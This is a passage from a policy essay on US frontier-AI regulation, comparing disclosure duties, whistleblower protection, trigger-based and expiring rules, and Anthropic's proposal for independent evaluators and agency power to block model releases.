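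They want companies to publish what is safe to publish and to report sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency. Reporting can take very little work. They estimate that a rule the Biden administration proposed, which never took effect, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They also want to protect employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 protects only staff whose job is to deal with catastrophic risks. A company that released a model like Mythos Preview to everyone without warning would probably have broken no law, so protection limited to reports of lawbreaking would not cover employees who reported the danger of such a release.

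To make use of the reports, governments need people who understand them. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, so Bullock proposes a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, makes the related complaint that most work on AI governance concentrates on the substance of the rules.

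A libertarian might object that this gives the government a new power and trusts it not to use that power where it isn't needed. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians must supervise the agencies, and they deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company for its position in a contract negotiation.

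Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers. People who disagree about almost everything else in this debate could therefore vote for a bill with these measures. Such a bill would also do well in the cost comparison, because C is close to zero.

The plan depends little on capability measurement until someone has to decide when to introduce stronger rules. The essay doesn't specify what level of ability should prompt that decision. Officials who clearly see a danger also can't do much about it without legal powers. If Congress then took even 12 months to grant them, the time horizon would grow tenfold in the meantime at the latest pace METR has measured.

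### Duties that wait for a trigger

Legislators can shorten that delay by passing a rule in advance that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Winter and Bullock mention such "if-then" rules as one way to keep regulation flexible. For example, a law could require outside testing of an AI company's security once any of its models can break into a simulated corporate network without help.

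A conditional rule largely solves the problem of repeal, because it imposes costs on society only if its condition is met. The rule that nobody could repeal for 20 years had an expected cost of 25, compared with 10 for waiting. If it took effect only when the danger was real, its expected cost would be 7.

That assumes a perfect trigger. If the test misses half of the real dangers, the expected loss rises to 8.5, which is still better than waiting. But if it also raises a false alarm in a fifth of the cases where there is no danger, the expected loss rises to 12.1. The benefit of the design therefore depends on how accurate the test is.

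METR's time horizon would make a poor trigger by itself. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide that neither the company nor the regulator could have shown whether a law with a 16-hour threshold applied to it. A legislature could decide such cases in advance, for instance by treating a model as above the threshold unless its developer shows otherwise. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but the law would also cover more models that are actually below the threshold. The law would also have to name who does the measuring, so that a company does not decide for itself whether it has crossed the threshold, as Anthropic does under its own policy.

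Direct tests of a particular danger make better triggers for rules. The UK institute's simulated networks already provide such a test for hacking, but there is no equally clear test for biological weapons.

A trigger also has to leave time to act. If capability doubles every 3.6 months and an agency needs six months to put a duty into practice, the trigger should sit at about a third of the dangerous level. For a law that takes two years, it would have to sit at about a hundredth. The agency could therefore start with evidence from models much closer to the dangerous ones, which eases the first half of Collingridge's dilemma.

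### Rules that expire

An expiry date is a cruder way to deal with the difficulty of repeal. The law lapses unless legislators renew it, so its supporters have to make their case again. In the example, a fixed three-year term lowers the cost of the hard-to-repeal rule from 25 to 8.

At the latest pace, the time horizon would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold rise. But three years gives a legislature little time to judge a law and renew it. If renewal takes two years, legislators must start work on it after only one year of experience with the law. Congress could also let a useful rule lapse by failing to agree. An expiry date therefore suits an expensive restriction better than a disclosure duty, which costs so little that losing it by accident would be a greater risk than keeping it too long.

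Legislators can also put an expiry date on a decision not to regulate. Winter and Bullock objected to the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because Congress would be unlikely to reverse or replace it. The June 2026 House draft proposed a milder, three-year override that covered only state laws on model development, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

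### The power to block a release: Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic's proposal goes well beyond disclosure. Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious safety incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, they would have to engage an independent evaluator and give it access to their best models and the unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish its own view, including whether the redactions were justified.

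A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or not qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the company from deploying more models until it fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers several ways to prevent abuse of these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each measure, and any emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a judge upheld it. The agency might also be barred from acting on its own view of the risk. Anthropic presents these as options to combine, and suggests that legislators could begin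 with a lighter version.

Only the last of the four grounds depends on knowing how dangerous a model is. A legislature could let an agency act on the other three immediately, which would in effect ban the release of large models that have not been properly examined by someone independent. Such a rule would not go out of date if the main danger turned out to be hacking instead of biological weapons.

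The last ground requires better measurement than any other design. An evaluator would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe from a model's abilities, its safeguards and its likely users. Neither METR's horizon nor a hacking test gives such an estimate. If the agency could not use its own judgement, the decision would depend entirely on the evaluators, and Anthropic admits that there are not yet enough mature ones. It also fears that companies will pick the most lenient, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random. The Institute for Security and Technology says of OpenAI's proposal that most of what the system would need does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The government would therefore have to develop the kind of state capacity Winter and Bullock want before it gains the power to block, or at least at the same time.

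Without such a law, governments may still block models, but they will improvise the standards. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5. According to Tech Policy Press, White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department restored access for a group of roughly 100. Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about interventions that bypass the normal process of government. A statute with stated grounds and a right of appeal would address that worry better than no statute.

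Anthropic's proposal is less clear about models that a company uses only internally. Risk reports would have to cover them if they were substantially riskier than the public ones, but the proposal does not specify whether the agency could stop their use. If AI does speed up AI research, these internal models will be the ones that do it. The reports would come six months apart, and at METR's latest pace the time horizon more than triples in that time.
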